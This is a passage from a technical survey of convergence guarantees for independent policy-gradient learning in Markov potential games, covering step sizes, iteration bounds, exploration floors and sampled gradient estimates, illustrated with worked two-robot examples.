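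Moving at the same time can still fail, because two moves that would each help alone may not help together. Suppose robot 1 is certain to choose L, robot 2 is certain to choose R, and both use step size 4. In one round, robot 1 switches to R and robot 2 switches to L, so they mismatch again. They keep swapping sides forever and earn nothing.

Short steps avoid this as long as the slope of Φ does not change too abruptly. Leonardos and colleagues bound the second derivatives of the values and conclude that the gradient of Φ changes by at most β times the distance moved, where

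β = 2nγA / (1 − γ)³

and A is the largest number of actions that any player has. The factor n is there because each player's slope responds to the policies of all n players. The power of 1 − γ reflects the long reach of a policy change, which alters the states that play visits at every later step. With step size η = 1/β, a standard result on gradient ascent guarantees that each round raises Φ by at least

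(η/2)·‖G‖², where G = (new π − old π)/η.

Since Φ has a maximum, G cannot stay large for ever.

### Why the climb stops only at equilibria

Hill-climbing can end on a poor local peak. Gradient domination, which Daskalakis and colleagues used for zero-sum games, rules this out for one player at a time. The argument compares player i's current policy with a best response πᵢ* to the others. Switching to πᵢ* gains

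(1/(1 − γ))·Σ d*(s)·Σ πᵢ*(aᵢ | s)·Advᵢ(s, aᵢ),

with the sums over states and player i's actions. Here d* gives the share of discounted time spent in each state after the switch, and the advantage Advᵢ(s, aᵢ) is what player i gains by taking aᵢ once instead of following its current policy. The gradient contains the same advantages, but weights them by d, the visits under the current profile. A profitable action can therefore escape the gradient's notice only in a state that current play rarely visits. Random restarts from μ limit how rare those visits can be, since d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s). This leads to

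best possible gain for player i ≤ (D/(1 − γ))·max over πᵢ′ of (πᵢ′ − πᵢ)·∇ᵢΦ(π).

The maximum on the right is the largest improvement player i could make if the slope of its value stayed constant. With D = 2 and γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 20, so if this maximum is at most 0.005 for every player, no player can gain more than 0.1 by changing policy alone. If the maximum is zero for every player, the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

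No such inequality holds for the players as a group, which is why the two robots can come to rest at (R, R).

Zhang, Ren and Li show that in any discounted Markov game where every policy profile visits every state with positive probability, the stationary points of projected gradient steps are exactly the Nash equilibria, whether or not the game has a potential. A potential guarantees that the players approach an equilibrium, whereas in matching pennies, which has no potential, they spiral away from it.

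### How many rounds the proof allows

The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues uses η = (1 − γ)³/(2nγA) for every player. From any initial policies, at least one profile among the first

T = 16·nγD²SA·Φmax / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

is an ε-Nash equilibrium. S is the number of states and Φmax is the maximum of the potential, shifted so that its minimum is zero. The bound comes from a budget. If ‖G‖ exceeded ε(1 − γ)/(2D√S) in all T rounds, Φ would have to rise by more than its entire range. Some round must therefore have a smaller G, and gradient domination converts this into a Nash gap of at most ε.

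T is large even for a tiny game. For two players with two actions each, two states, D = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and Φmax = 1, the step size is about 0.00014 and T is about 4.6 billion. Halving ε multiplies T by four. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 110,000, even if nothing else in the formula changes.

These constants come from the 2021 preprint, and two of them need small corrections. At γ = 0 the formula for β gives zero, which would imply that slopes never change, but robot 1's slope depends on what robot 2 does. The individual terms in the proof support 2nA/(1 − γ)³, without the factor of γ in the numerator. The proof also bounds the distance between two policies by √S, but they can be √(2S) apart. With both corrections, the example needs about 10.2 billion rounds. The 1/ε² rate is unaffected, and polynomial convergence remained the main result when Leonardos and colleagues published the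 paper at ICLR in 2022.

The parallel theorem has the same shape but controls a different quantity:

| | Leonardos and colleagues | Zhang, Ren and Li |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step size | (1 − γ)³/(2nγA) | (1 − γ)³/(2·ΣAᵢ) |
| Rounds | 16·nγD²SA·Φmax/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 64·M²S·ΣAᵢ·(Φmax − Φmin)/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| What is at most ε | the gap in the best round | the root mean square of the gap over all rounds |
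| As learning goes on for ever | no claim | the gap goes to zero |

ΣAᵢ is the total number of actions across all players. M is the largest ratio between the visits to one state under any two policy profiles, whereas D compares a profile's visits with the starting distribution. M can be as large as D/(1 − γ), which is 20 in the example. The second bound is about 20 billion rounds when M is 20 and about 205 million when M is 2.

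Both bounds grow with the sum of the players' action counts, or something close to it, rather than their product. Ten players with five actions each have 50 actions in total but almost 9.8 million joint actions. As Zhang, Ren and Li point out, the bound for a central learner that runs projected gradient ascent over joint actions grows with the number of joint actions. However, the central learner finds the best joint policy, while independent players find only some equilibrium. Ding and colleagues later obtained a 1/ε² bound that does not explicitly depend on the number of states. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2022) proved convergence for natural policy gradient in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient always converges in Markov Potential Games*.

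### The start selects the equilibrium

The equilibrium the players reach depends on where they start. Suppose both robots start at x = y = 0.5 with step size 0.5. Robot 1's gradient is 0.5 for L and 0.3 for R, so the gradient step moves its probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.65), and the projection subtracts 0.2 from each to give (0.55, 0.45). Robot 2's probabilities change in the same way. In the next round, the gradient is 0.55 for L and 0.27 for R, and x and y both rise to 0.62. After five rounds, the robots are at (L, L).

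If the robots instead start at x = y = 0.3, the gradient is 0.3 for L and 0.42 for R, and after the projection both choose L with probability 0.27. They reach (R, R), the worse equilibrium, after five rounds. Each step raises their common value, from 0.384 to 0.393 in the first round, but moves them further from the better outcome.

With this step size, every starting point above the line x + y = 0.75 leads to (L, L), and every one below it leads to (R, R). If the robots draw their initial probabilities uniformly at random, they end at (R, R), the worse equilibrium, 28% of the time. Starting points exactly on the line lead to the mixed equilibrium at x = y = 0.375, but any deviation from the line, however small, leads the robots to (L, L) or (R, R) instead.

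Zhang, Ren and Li prove a more general result. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes policy alone does worse. In a Markov potential game whose potential is not constant, the strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of Φ. An equilibrium in which every player gives every action positive probability is a saddle point, with higher values of Φ arbitrarily close by. Gradient players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it, even in Markov games without a potential, but the theorem guarantees this only in a small region. For (L, L), the guarantee requires each robot to start with a probability of at least 0.992 on L.

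The highest peak of Φ can also be an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another equilibrium. Suppose each robot also receives a bonus of 0.5 whenever the other one chooses R. Φ depends on each player's incentive to change its own action, which the bonus doesn't affect. Φ and the gradient steps therefore stay the same, and 72% of random starts still lead to (L, L). But each robot now receives 1.1 at (R, R) and only 1 at (L, L).

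### Which round was the good one?

The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues gives only a best-iterate guarantee. The proof relates the gap to ‖G‖, so an outside observer who saw all the players' movements could identify a good round, but each player sees only its own part of G.

That part can be zero when the group is far from equilibrium. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.375, robot 1 earns the same from L and R, so it does not move. Robot 2 could raise its reward from 0.375 to 0.6 by choosing L, so the Nash gap is 0.225. Robot 1 can tell only that it has nothing to gain at the moment, not whether robot 2 does. If the players were allowed to send messages, one bit per player per round would be enough. Each player would announce whether its own part of G is below the threshold divided by √n, and if all of them are, the joint G is below the threshold.

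Stopping at the first good round may also be unwise. From x = y = 0.376, just above the mixed equilibrium, the robots start with a gap of only 0.001 and barely move at first. The gap grows to about 0.156 after 17 rounds, but after 20 rounds the robots are at (L, L) and the gap is zero. A rule that stops when movement is small would leave them at the start, where each gets 0.375 instead of the 1 it would get after 20 rounds.

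Zhang, Ren and Li's theorem bounds the squared gap averaged over rounds, so the players can pick a round uniformly at random. If the mean squared gap is at most ε², the gap in that round is at most √3ε with probability at least two thirds. To guarantee a gap below ε with probability at least 0.99, the players need a mean squared gap of at most ε²/100, and the bound then requires 100 times as many rounds. They must also all pick the same round, because the theorem does not cover combinations of policies from different rounds. They could agree on a random stopping time before learning starts, which requires coordination in advance but no messages during learning.

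Players can instead keep learning indefinitely. Because the bound on the average holds for every sufficiently large T, the squared gaps over an infinite run have a finite sum, and the number of rounds in which the gap exceeds ε is at most the bound in the table. Those rounds can come late, as they do when the robots start close to the dividing line. The policies in use therefore approach equilibrium, but the theorem does not specify a round after which they are guaranteed to stay close.

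### How independent the players are

Leonardos and colleagues call the updates independent, which describes the method well when players estimate their gradients from play, as in a companion theorem in the same paper. Exact gradients, however, require computing d(s) and Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for every state and action, and both depend on the transition probabilities and on everyone's current policy. Robot 1's exact gradient, for example, is (y, 0.6(1 − y)). Its first entry is robot 2's probability of choosing L, so an oracle that gives robot 1 its gradient also reveals robot 2's policy. In larger games a player cannot always infer the others' policies from its gradient, but the oracle still needs their updated policies after every round to compute it.

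The assumption of a common step size can be relaxed. It makes the joint update identical to gradient ascent on Φ, so the proof can cite a textbook result. This is no longer true if each player i uses its own step size ηᵢ, but Φ still increases if the step sizes are small enough. Let Δᵢ be player i's movement in one round. Because of the projection, the players' moves raise Φ to first order by at least the sum of ‖Δᵢ‖²/ηᵢ. The curvature of Φ can reduce this gain by at most β/2 times the sum of ‖Δᵢ‖². Every round therefore still raises Φ if no step size exceeds 1/β, and the smallest step size determines the guaranteed speed of convergence.

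The players must share an upper bound on their step sizes. This bound depends on the number of players and the size of the largest action set, neither of which a player can observe from its own states, actions and rewards. The players could all use a very small step size instead, but convergence would then take a very long time. Unlike the zero-sum theorem, this result does not require one player to learn more slowly than another, so nobody needs to assign roles.

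### Which games have a potential

These theorems apply only to Markov games that have a potential function Φ. Leonardos and colleagues give examples of games that have none, even though the rewards in each state form a one-shot potential game.

One example has two states, 0 and 1, and two players, A and B, who each choose action 0 or 1. Player A receives 2 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and player B receives 2 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. The actions don't affect the immediate reward, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. The next state is the exclusive or (xor) of the current state and the two actions, so the state stays the same if the actions match and changes if they differ. A prefers state 0 and B prefers state 1, and either player can reverse the outcome by changing its action, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state.

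To prove that this game has no potential, Leonardos and colleagues first show that every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. They start at a profile that maximises Φ, which must be an equilibrium. If a player randomises there, they replace its policy with a deterministic best response, which always exists because the player faces a single-agent problem. The player was already best-responding, so its value doesn't change. Φ therefore stays at its maximum, and the new profile is also an equilibrium. After at most n replacements, every policy is deterministic. The xor game has no deterministic equilibrium, because whichever actions the two players choose in a state, one of them would gain by switching.

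There are obstacles besides conflict. In another counterexample, two players both want to stay in a state where they can coordinate. If both choose action 0, they receive rewards of 5 and 2 and play again. After any other pair of actions, they receive one last pair of rewards and none after that: (−5, −4) if only the first player chooses action 1, (−1, −2) if only the second does, and (1, 4) if both do. The rewards in this state form a one-shot potential game.

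A loop of single switches shows that the whole game has no exact potential. With γ = 0.9, staying for ever gives the first player a value of 50 and the second a value of 20. Suppose the first player switches to 1, the second does the same, the first switches back, and then the second switches back. These switches change the switching player's own value by −55, +8, −2 and +22 in turn. An exact potential Φ would change by the same amounts, which would have to add up to zero because the players end where they started, but they add up to −27. With γ = 0 the changes are −10, +8, −2 and +4, which do add up to zero. The difference arises because each player's policy determines how long the game lasts, and so how often the player collects the part of its reward that depends only on the other player's action.

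A Markov potential game can also have a zero-sum state. Leonardos and colleagues construct a game that starts with matching pennies. In the next step, each player receives what the other won, multiplied by 1/γ to offset the discount. Play then moves to a state with a potential and returns to matching pennies with a probability that the players cannot influence. The combined game has a potential because matching pennies doesn't change either player's total discounted payoff, which makes the example correct but rather special.

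Two sufficient conditions cover more natural cases, and both require a one-shot potential game in every state. The first is that the players' actions have no influence on the next state, as when drivers choose routes each day and only the weather changes the roads. The second is that each player's own policy has no effect on the expected discounted total of its private reward terms. Teams with identical rewards always satisfy the second condition, but it is hard for other games to meet when actions affect the state. Zhang, Ren and Li concede that the definition of a Markov potential game is strong and difficult to verify in general. They point to applications with continuous states and actions, including models of shared fisheries and of devices competing for a communication channel.

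The result partly extends to games without an exact potential. In a weighted potential game, the change in Φ is a fixed positive multiple wᵢ of the change in player i's value. The theorem still holds for these games, but the running time depends on the weights. An ordinal potential game requires only that Φ and the player's value rise and fall together, as they do in the coordination game with the −27 loop. Leonardos and colleagues argue in a brief remark that gradient players still converge in the long run in ordinal potential games, but they give no convergence rate because they have no bound on how quickly the slope of Φ changes.

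### Eight agents choosing a place to be

Leonardos and colleagues tested the method on a crowding problem with eight agents, four facilities called A to D, and two states. In the safe state, an agent's reward is the number of agents at its facility times the facility's weight, which is lowest for A and highest for D, so agents prefer crowded facilities with high weights. If more than four agents are at one facility, the game enters a distancing state, where every reward drops by a large constant. The game returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two agents.

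The agents used γ = 0.99, episodes of 20 steps, and gradients estimated from batches of 20. In all ten runs they learned to split evenly between C and D in the safe state, the split that earns the most without triggering the penalty, and to stand two to a facility in the distancing state. Their step size was 0.0001, about 6,300 times larger than the 0.000000016 the theorem requires. When each agent's step size was drawn separately from between 0.00005 and 0.0005, they reached the same outcome faster, because some agents took larger steps. The theoretical step size is therefore very conservative for this game, though runs no longer converged consistently at 0.001.

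The learning curves show how far the policies were from the final ones, so they measure convergence to those policies and not the Nash gap. The agents also converged to equilibria in variants with 16 agents and five facilities, with a different penalty at each facility, and with random changes of state, though some variants took many more rounds. With the higher level of randomness, the agents spent a long time at an approximate equilibrium before reaching an equilibrium.

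The experiment supports the method more than the theorem, because the game fails the loop test and so has no exact potential. Suppose that in the safe state four of the other six agents are at D, two are at C, and agent 2 is at B. Agent 1 can choose A, which keeps play in the safe state forever, or D, which triggers the distancing state. There, agent 1 and the six others all choose C, so play never returns to the safe state, and agent 2 chooses between A and C. Agent 1 first switches from A to D in the safe state, and agent 2 then switches from A to C in the distancing state. Agent 1 then switches back, followed by agent 2. The changes in agent 1's payoff from its two switches add up to −99 times the weight of C. Agent 2 gains 99 times (eight times the weight of C minus the weight of A) from its first switch and nothing from switching back, because play no longer reaches the distancing state.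 The total is 99 times (seven times the weight of C minus the weight of A), which is positive because C has the larger weight. The agents converged anyway, so an exact potential, though sufficient for success, is evidently not necessary.

### Beyond sums of rewards

The same proof strategy also works for utilities more general than ordinary rewards. Barakat and colleagues study players whose utility depends on their occupancy measure, which lists how often they visit each combination of state and action. Suppose two robots each choose one of two rooms to patrol every round, and both want the team to divide its time equally between the rooms. A fixed reward per visit cannot express this goal, because the value of another visit depends on how often the team has already been there. The team's utility can instead be minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between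 its average occupancy and an even split. This utility is zero, its maximum, if each robot takes a different room, and −0.69 if both stay in the same room throughout.

With such utilities, a player's total is no longer a sum over steps, so value functions do not carry over directly, and a mixture of two best-response policies need not be a best response. Barakat and colleagues nevertheless prove gradient domination for each player, assuming its utility is jointly concave in all the players' occupancy measures. When the other players' policies are fixed, their occupancies change linearly with the player's own occupancy. The utility is therefore concave in that occupancy, and every local maximum there is global. If the starting distribution covers every state, this property carries over to the player's policy.

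The fixed points of projected gradient steps are then exactly the Nash equilibria, as before. An equilibrium must exist because the update is a continuous map from the set of policy profiles to itself, and so has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. If the utilities have a common potential, Barakat and colleagues use the same ascent argument to prove a 1/ε² bound for exact gradients. However, joint concavity excludes some simple utilities, such as the product of two players' occupancies.

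## Replacing exact gradients with sampled play in discounted games

The 2021 theorems assume that every player knows the exact gradient of its value before each update. In practice, a player observes only the states it visits, the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. It can estimate the gradient from these, but the estimate is noisy, and controlling the noise requires assumptions that the exact-gradient theorems did not need.

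### Estimating a gradient from one's own rewards

Leonardos and colleagues use the REINFORCE estimator in a game that stops with probability 1 − γ after every step. All players keep their policies fixed during a run. When the run ends at some random step T, player i computes

ĝᵢ = (total reward of player i from step 0 to step T) · Σ ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s),

where the sum covers the states and actions of that run. The random stopping takes the place of the discount factor. Each term in the sum is a score. If player i took an action that had probability p, the score is 1/p for that action and zero for the others.

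The two robots play for a single step. At x = y = 0.5, there is a 0.25 probability that both choose L. Robot 1 then gets a reward of 1, and its gradient estimate is 1/0.5 = 2 for L and 0 for R. There is also a 0.25 probability that both choose R, which gives estimates of 0 for L and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for R. If they mismatch, the reward and both estimates are zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for L and 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 for R. This equals the true gradient (y, 0.6(1 − y)), although no single run produces those numbers.

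Robot 1 did not need to know y, and the same holds in larger games. The probability of a run is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and all the players' action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only player i's own action probabilities depend on πᵢ, so the other terms drop out when player i takes the slope with respect to πᵢ.

The estimate is unbiased only if the run stops at random. If the players always stopped after 20 steps with γ = 0.99, the run would cover only 18% of the total discounted weight. Zhang, Ren and Li object in *Gradient play in stochastic games* that unbiased estimates are hard to obtain in general. Their objection is fair for a process that nobody can stop and restart, but less so for a computer game. The crowding experiment of Leonardos and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because its agents played 20-step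 episodes and estimated action values and state visits separately.

### Rare actions and the exploration floor

The trouble starts when an action becomes rare. Both robots choose L with probability xy, and robot 1's estimate for L is then 1/x, so the average of its square is

xy · (1/x)² = y/x.

With y = 0.5, this second moment is 1 at x = 0.5, 50 at x = 0.01 and 500 at x = 0.001, while the quantity robot 1 is estimating stays at 0.5. To get a standard error of 0.05, robot 1 needs 300 runs at x = 0.5 and about 200,000 at x = 0.001. Learners cannot simply avoid this region, because the equilibria at (L, L) and (R, R) lie on its edge.

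The remedy, which Leonardos and colleagues take from the zero-sum work of Daskalakis and colleagues, is a floor under every action's probability:

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = (1 − ξ)·θᵢ(aᵢ | s) + ξ/Aᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the policy that player i is learning, ξ is the exploration rate and Aᵢ is the number of actions player i has. Each robot now plays L with probability at least ξ/2, so the second moment is at most 2y/ξ. With several states and steps, the bound is 24A²/(ξ(1 − γ)⁴), where A is the largest number of actions any player has.

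Suppose ξ = 0.1 and both robots have learned to go left. The floor still makes each one play R 5% of the time, so they earn 0.904 on average, and either could get 0.95 by always playing L. This gap of 0.046 comes from the exploration, so more data can't remove it.

Switching exploration off after learning helps in this example, but not always. All players explore at once, so each learns what works against partners who sometimes act at random, and this may not work once they stop exploring. With ten players and ξ = 0.1, at least one player is exploring in 65% of steps. A high enough exploration rate can also remove an equilibrium. L becomes the better choice for a robot when the other plays L more than 37.5% of the time. At ξ = 0.8 each robot plays L at least 40% of the time, so the robots can no longer settle on R.

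### Where the sixth power comes from

Leonardos and colleagues set ξ = ε² and use the step size

η = ε⁴(1 − γ)³γ / (48nD²A²S).

An ε-Nash equilibrium provably appears, in expectation, within on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, each of which uses one run of the game.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. With ξ = ε², the second moment of the estimate is of order 1/ε². To keep the noise it adds below the squared slope that the players are trying to detect, which is of order ε², η must be as small as order ε⁴. Each iteration then raises Φ by about η·ε² = ε⁶ while the players are far from equilibrium. Φ has a limited range, so there can be at most about 1/ε⁶ such iterations. Halving ε multiplies this limit by 64, compared with 4 for exact gradients.

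The choice ξ = ε² looks smaller than necessary. Forced exploration lowers the value a player can achieve by an amount proportional to ξ, so ξ of order ε should be enough, and the same counting argument then gives 1/ε⁵.

The preprint's constants are less reliable than its exponent of ε. For the small game in the previous section, with two players, two actions, two states, D = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 840 million iterations. The exact-gradient theorem gives 4.6 billion, and adding noise should not make learning faster. The formula even falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. The error seems to come from bounding how far a profile moves instead of that movement divided by a step length. Correcting it changes the powers of n, A and 1 − γ but not the 1/ε⁶ factor.

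The theorem bounds the gap only in expectation. For some iteration, the gap averaged over all possible runs is at most ε, but in a particular run the gap at that iteration may be much larger. As with exact gradients, the players don't know which iteration it is. Leonardos and colleagues can convert this into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, but the number of iterations then grows as 1/δ⁴, so lowering the failure probability from 10% to 0.1% multiplies that number by 100 million. They note that the dependence should ideally be logarithmic, which would require controlling higher moments of the estimate, and that averaging several runs per iteration would make this possible.

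### Long batches on one continuing run

Zhang, Ren and Li do without restarts and get the logarithm. Their players hold their policies fixed for a long batch of steps along a single run. During the batch, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with the other players' behaviour averaged into its rewards and transitions, and it estimates that problem by counting:

1. For each state and own action, the player records the average reward and how often each next state followed. It also records how often each state follows each other state overall.
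2. From these tables it computes Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) by solving a system of linear equations. A similar system gives d(s), the share of discounted time in each state, for a starting distribution that the player must know.
3. It multiplies the two, divides by 1 − γ to get the gradient, takes a step and projects the result onto the policies that respect the exploration floor.

The player sees only states, its own actions and its own rewards, so the method counts as independent learning. The player also estimates transition probabilities, though only those of its own averaged problem, so the method is not model-free.

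Restarts are unnecessary because the game is assumed to keep reaching every state. For some number of steps τ, each state has at least a fixed positive probability of occurring after τ steps, whatever the starting state and the policies. A warehouse with a one-way door violates this assumption, and so does the coordination game with the −27 loop, which never returns to its first state.

Zhang, Ren and Li prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared gap over the updates is at most ε² after about 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε⁴ steps of play before each, or about 1/ε⁶ steps in total. The number of steps before each update grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, so lowering δ from 10% to 0.1% increases it by about 15% in the small example. The same change multiplies the bound of Leonardos and colleagues by 100 million. But the constants in Zhang, Ren and Li's theorem are enormous. If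 each of the two states comes up with probability at least 0.25 at every step, and no policy visits a state more than twice as often as another policy does, the theorem requires more than 10²³ steps before every update.

Some of this sampling is needed only in games. A single learner can reuse old data because the transition probabilities stay the same when its policy changes. In a game, the averaged problem each player faces changes whenever another player updates its policy, so the players discard their tables and start again.

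All players must also start and end their batches at the same time. If robot 1 updates its policy halfway through robot 2's batch, robot 2's table combines data from two different problems. The players therefore need a common clock and batch length. The length in the theorem depends on the number of players, the size of the largest action set and the game's mixing, and a player can't determine any of these from its own rewards.

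### Updates that ignore how often a state comes up

Ding and colleagues changed the update itself. They removed the factor d(s)/(1 − γ), which slows learning in states that play rarely visits:

πᵢ(· | s) ← Proj( πᵢ(· | s) + η·Qᵢ(s, ·) ).

A one-point difference between two actions now has the same effect in every state.

This direction is no longer the gradient of Φ, so the standard ascent argument doesn't apply. Ding and colleagues instead compare what two players gain by switching policies together with the sum of what each would gain by switching alone. The difference is a cross term that could cancel the gains, and they show that it stays small enough if η is small. With exact values, the number of iterations is of order

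min(D, S)⁴·nA·C / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²),

where C bounds how much Φ can vary. They have a second bound with a milder dependence on mismatch, but it grows as 1/ε⁴.

The number of states S appears only as a cap on D, which makes the bound usable in very large games. With D = 2 and a million states, min(D, S)⁴ is 16, while the corresponding factor in the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues, D²S, is four million. If D = S = 100, however, the new factor is larger, at 100 million compared with one million. D often grows with the number of states, but when the players' actions don't influence the transitions and play starts from the long-run distribution of states, D equals 1 in a game of any size.

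The cap keeps the bound finite even if the starting distribution misses some states and D is infinite. This is possible only because the oracle gives Qᵢ(s, ·) for every state, including states nobody visits, which sampling cannot do.

### Regression in place of a table

For the sampled version, Ding and colleagues assume that each player has a list of d features for every state and own action, and that the true action value is always a weighted sum of them:

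Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = w₁φ₁(s, aᵢ) + … + w_dφ_d(s, aᵢ).

A warehouse robot might use its distance to the dock, its battery level and whether the aisle ahead is free as features. It then learns d weights, one per feature, instead of one number for each state and action, and the number of states may be infinite. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

Each round of data collection starts from a fixed distribution of states. Each player privately draws two random numbers, h and h′, whose typical size depends on γ. If a player draws h = 4 and h′ = 3, it records the state and its action at step 4 and adds up its rewards from steps 4, 5 and 6. Drawing h at random makes the recorded state a fair sample of discounted visits, and drawing h′ at random makes the reward sum an unbiased estimate of Qᵢ. After K rounds with policies held fixed, each player fits its weights by least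 squares and updates its policy.

The fit is accurate for actions the player takes often but may be poor for rare ones, so the player again needs an exploration floor ξ. If the average squared error is e, the estimate for an action played with probability ξ can be off by about √(e/ξ), while exploration adds an error of about ξ. The two are equal when ξ is about the cube root of e. Since e falls as 1/K, the remaining error falls as 1/K^(1/3), and reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds per update. With about 1/ε² updates, the total is about 1/ε⁵ rounds. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 rounds instead of the million that 1/ε⁶ gives.

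This was apparently the first guarantee for Markov potential games with function approximation, and it also improves the exponent in the tabular case. Mao and colleagues later reduced the noise further by adding momentum in the episodic setting. The linearity assumption is demanding because the same features must fit Qᵢ exactly for every combination of policies the players might use, even though Qᵢ changes as the others learn. The bound also depends on D again, this time without the cap, because regression gives little information about states that the data never reach.

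In the crowding game of Leonardos and colleagues, the new update still worked with a step size of 0.002, twice the size that had made the older method unreliable. In three runs with different random seeds, it settled sooner than the older method did with a step size of 0.0001.

### One rule for partners and for rivals

Players may not know whether they share a goal or have opposite ones. Plain gradient steps are no help here, since they climb Φ in potential games but spiral outwards in matching pennies. Ding and colleagues show that a different rule works for both. In each state, a player keeps a base policy b and plays a policy p:

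b ← Proj(b + ηg), then p ← Proj(b + ηg),

where g holds the latest action values. The second line uses g again as a forecast of the next round. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, plain simultaneous steps along the action values multiply the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.04 per round. The optimistic version multiplies it by about 0.96 in the long run. (The players move as far per round as they did earlier with step size 0.05, when each policy was a single number.)

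Games with several states also need a critic that stores an estimate of each state's value and updates it slowly, so that the problem in each state doesn't change faster than the players can adapt. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues had already proved convergence in two-player zero-sum Markov games. Ding and colleagues proved that the policies in use converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with identical rewards. They also showed that in both kinds of game, the average gap falls to at most ε after about 1/ε⁶ iterations.

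The players don't need to know what type of game they are playing, but computing the critic requires the reward of every joint action and the transition probabilities. The result therefore relies on exact values and doesn't provide a way to learn from samples. It also doesn't cover potential games in which the players' rewards differ.

### What took the oracle's place

The three sampled methods gather their data differently:

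| Work | Where data collection starts | What stays frozen | What the game must satisfy | Amount of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leonardos and colleagues | a restart before every run | all policies, for one run | finite D | about 1/ε⁶ runs |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | wherever play has got to | all policies, for a batch of about 1/ε⁴ steps | every state keeps coming up under all policies | about 1/ε⁶ steps |
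| Ding and colleagues | a restart before every round | all policies, for about 1/ε³ rounds | finite D, action values linear in the features | about 1/ε⁵ rounds |

None of them needs a full simulator, with which the method of Barakat and colleagues gets by on about 1/ε⁴ samples.

If restarts only return the game to its normal opening position, ordinary play provides them. But a finite D requires the starting states to cover every state that some policy can reach, and the opening position seldom does. Someone must then be able to place the system in states of their choosing, which is a limited form of simulator access. Even with that access, learning may take many iterations. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, D can be as large as 1,000, and the iteration count of Leonardos and colleagues contains D⁴, which is then a trillion.

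Players don't need a simulator to freeze their policies, but they do need to agree on when to do so. This is slightly harder in the scheme of Ding and colleagues, where a round must last until the player with the largest h + h′ has its data. Each player draws these values randomly and privately, so the players need a signal that everyone has finished. In the paper, a "game oracle" runs the rounds and therefore does some coordinating, which is easy to overlook.

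Zhang, Ren and Li assume mixing, which is a property of the game and gives nobody control over the state. This assumption suits a system that runs continuously and never gets stuck. Etesami later removed both restarts and D from the bounds.

### When the environment responds to the policies

All these results treat the rewards and transition probabilities as fixed. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, let them depend on the policies the players deploy. Their example is AI assistants that gradually change their users' preferences, a change that affects later conversations and that competing agents can exploit. They call such responses performative effects, and assume that each deployed policy profile produces a Markov potential game.

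The transition probabilities dropped out of the scores because they did not depend on the player's policy. Now they do, so the gradient estimator misses the policy's effect on them. A player that follows the estimate is following the gradient of its value with the environment held fixed in its current state.

For example, suppose a single recommender system suggests news with probability p and music otherwise. Music always earns 0.4, but readers tire of news, so news earns 1 − p. The system earns the most at p = 0.3, where it gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49. But at that point news earns 0.7 and music only 0.4, so the gradient pushes p higher. p stops changing only at 0.6, where both earn 0.4.

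Sahitaj and colleagues call a profile like p = 0.6 performatively stable, meaning that no player can gain by changing policy if the environment stays as it is. A Nash equilibrium in their sense also takes the environment's response into account. They prove that a stable profile always exists when the response is continuous in a suitable sense, and that it is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error governed by

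δ = (1/(1 − γ))·(ωᵣ + γωₚ√S/(1 − γ)).

Here ωᵣ and ωₚ bound how strongly rewards and transitions react to a change of policy. Long horizons amplify weak reactions, so with γ = 0.9, two states and ωᵣ = ωₚ = 0.001, δ is already 0.137.

Convergence suffers as well, because the proofs for fixed games rely on the limited range of a single Φ. When the environment responds, each update replaces Φ with a slightly different function, which can leave more room to increase than the previous one did. The bound on the average gap for Ding and colleagues' update with exact values therefore contains a term proportional to √δ that does not shrink with more rounds. The version for sampled play omits a factor of T from this term, and that omission would make the term vanish as the number of rounds grows. Sampling noise can't remove an error that remains with exact values, so the exact-value version is safer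 to rely on. For natural policy gradient, Sahitaj and colleagues prove convergence without such an error term, but their proof requires exact values and a lower bound on the probability of the best action.

They tested sampled versions on the crowding game with ten random seeds, sometimes replacing the agents' actions with ones that suit a perturbed copy of the game. The agents took longer to settle as this effect grew stronger. When the replacement probability reached 0.15, the policies stopped approaching a single point and kept moving within a region, in some cases apparently back and forth. The curves plot the distance to the average of each run's last ten policies, so they show whether learning settled, not how much an agent could still have gained by deviating.

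## Episodic games without a model or messages

The sampled methods for discounted games needed restarts from a well-chosen spread of states, or long batches during which no player changed policy. Mao and colleagues (ICML 2022) came closer to fully independent, model-free learning in an episodic game, which lasts H steps and then restarts from the same initial state distribution. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. It sends no messages and may not even know that the other players exist. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities, and stores only its current policy, its previous policy and a running estimate of its gradient.

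### A potential for games of fixed length

The potential Φ has the same definition as in discounted games, with player i's expected total reward over the H steps as its value Vᵢ. Policies may depend on the step, so the gradient has an entry for each step h, state and action:

∂Vᵢ / ∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s, h) = dₕ(s) · Qᵢₕ(s, aᵢ).

Here dₕ(s) is the probability that play is in state s at step h, and Qᵢₕ(s, aᵢ) is player i's expected reward from that step on if it takes action aᵢ.

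Mao and colleagues found no gradient-domination result for such games in the literature, so they proved one. For each player i,

best possible gain ≤ R · max over πᵢ′ of (πᵢ′ − πᵢ)·∇ᵢΦ(π),

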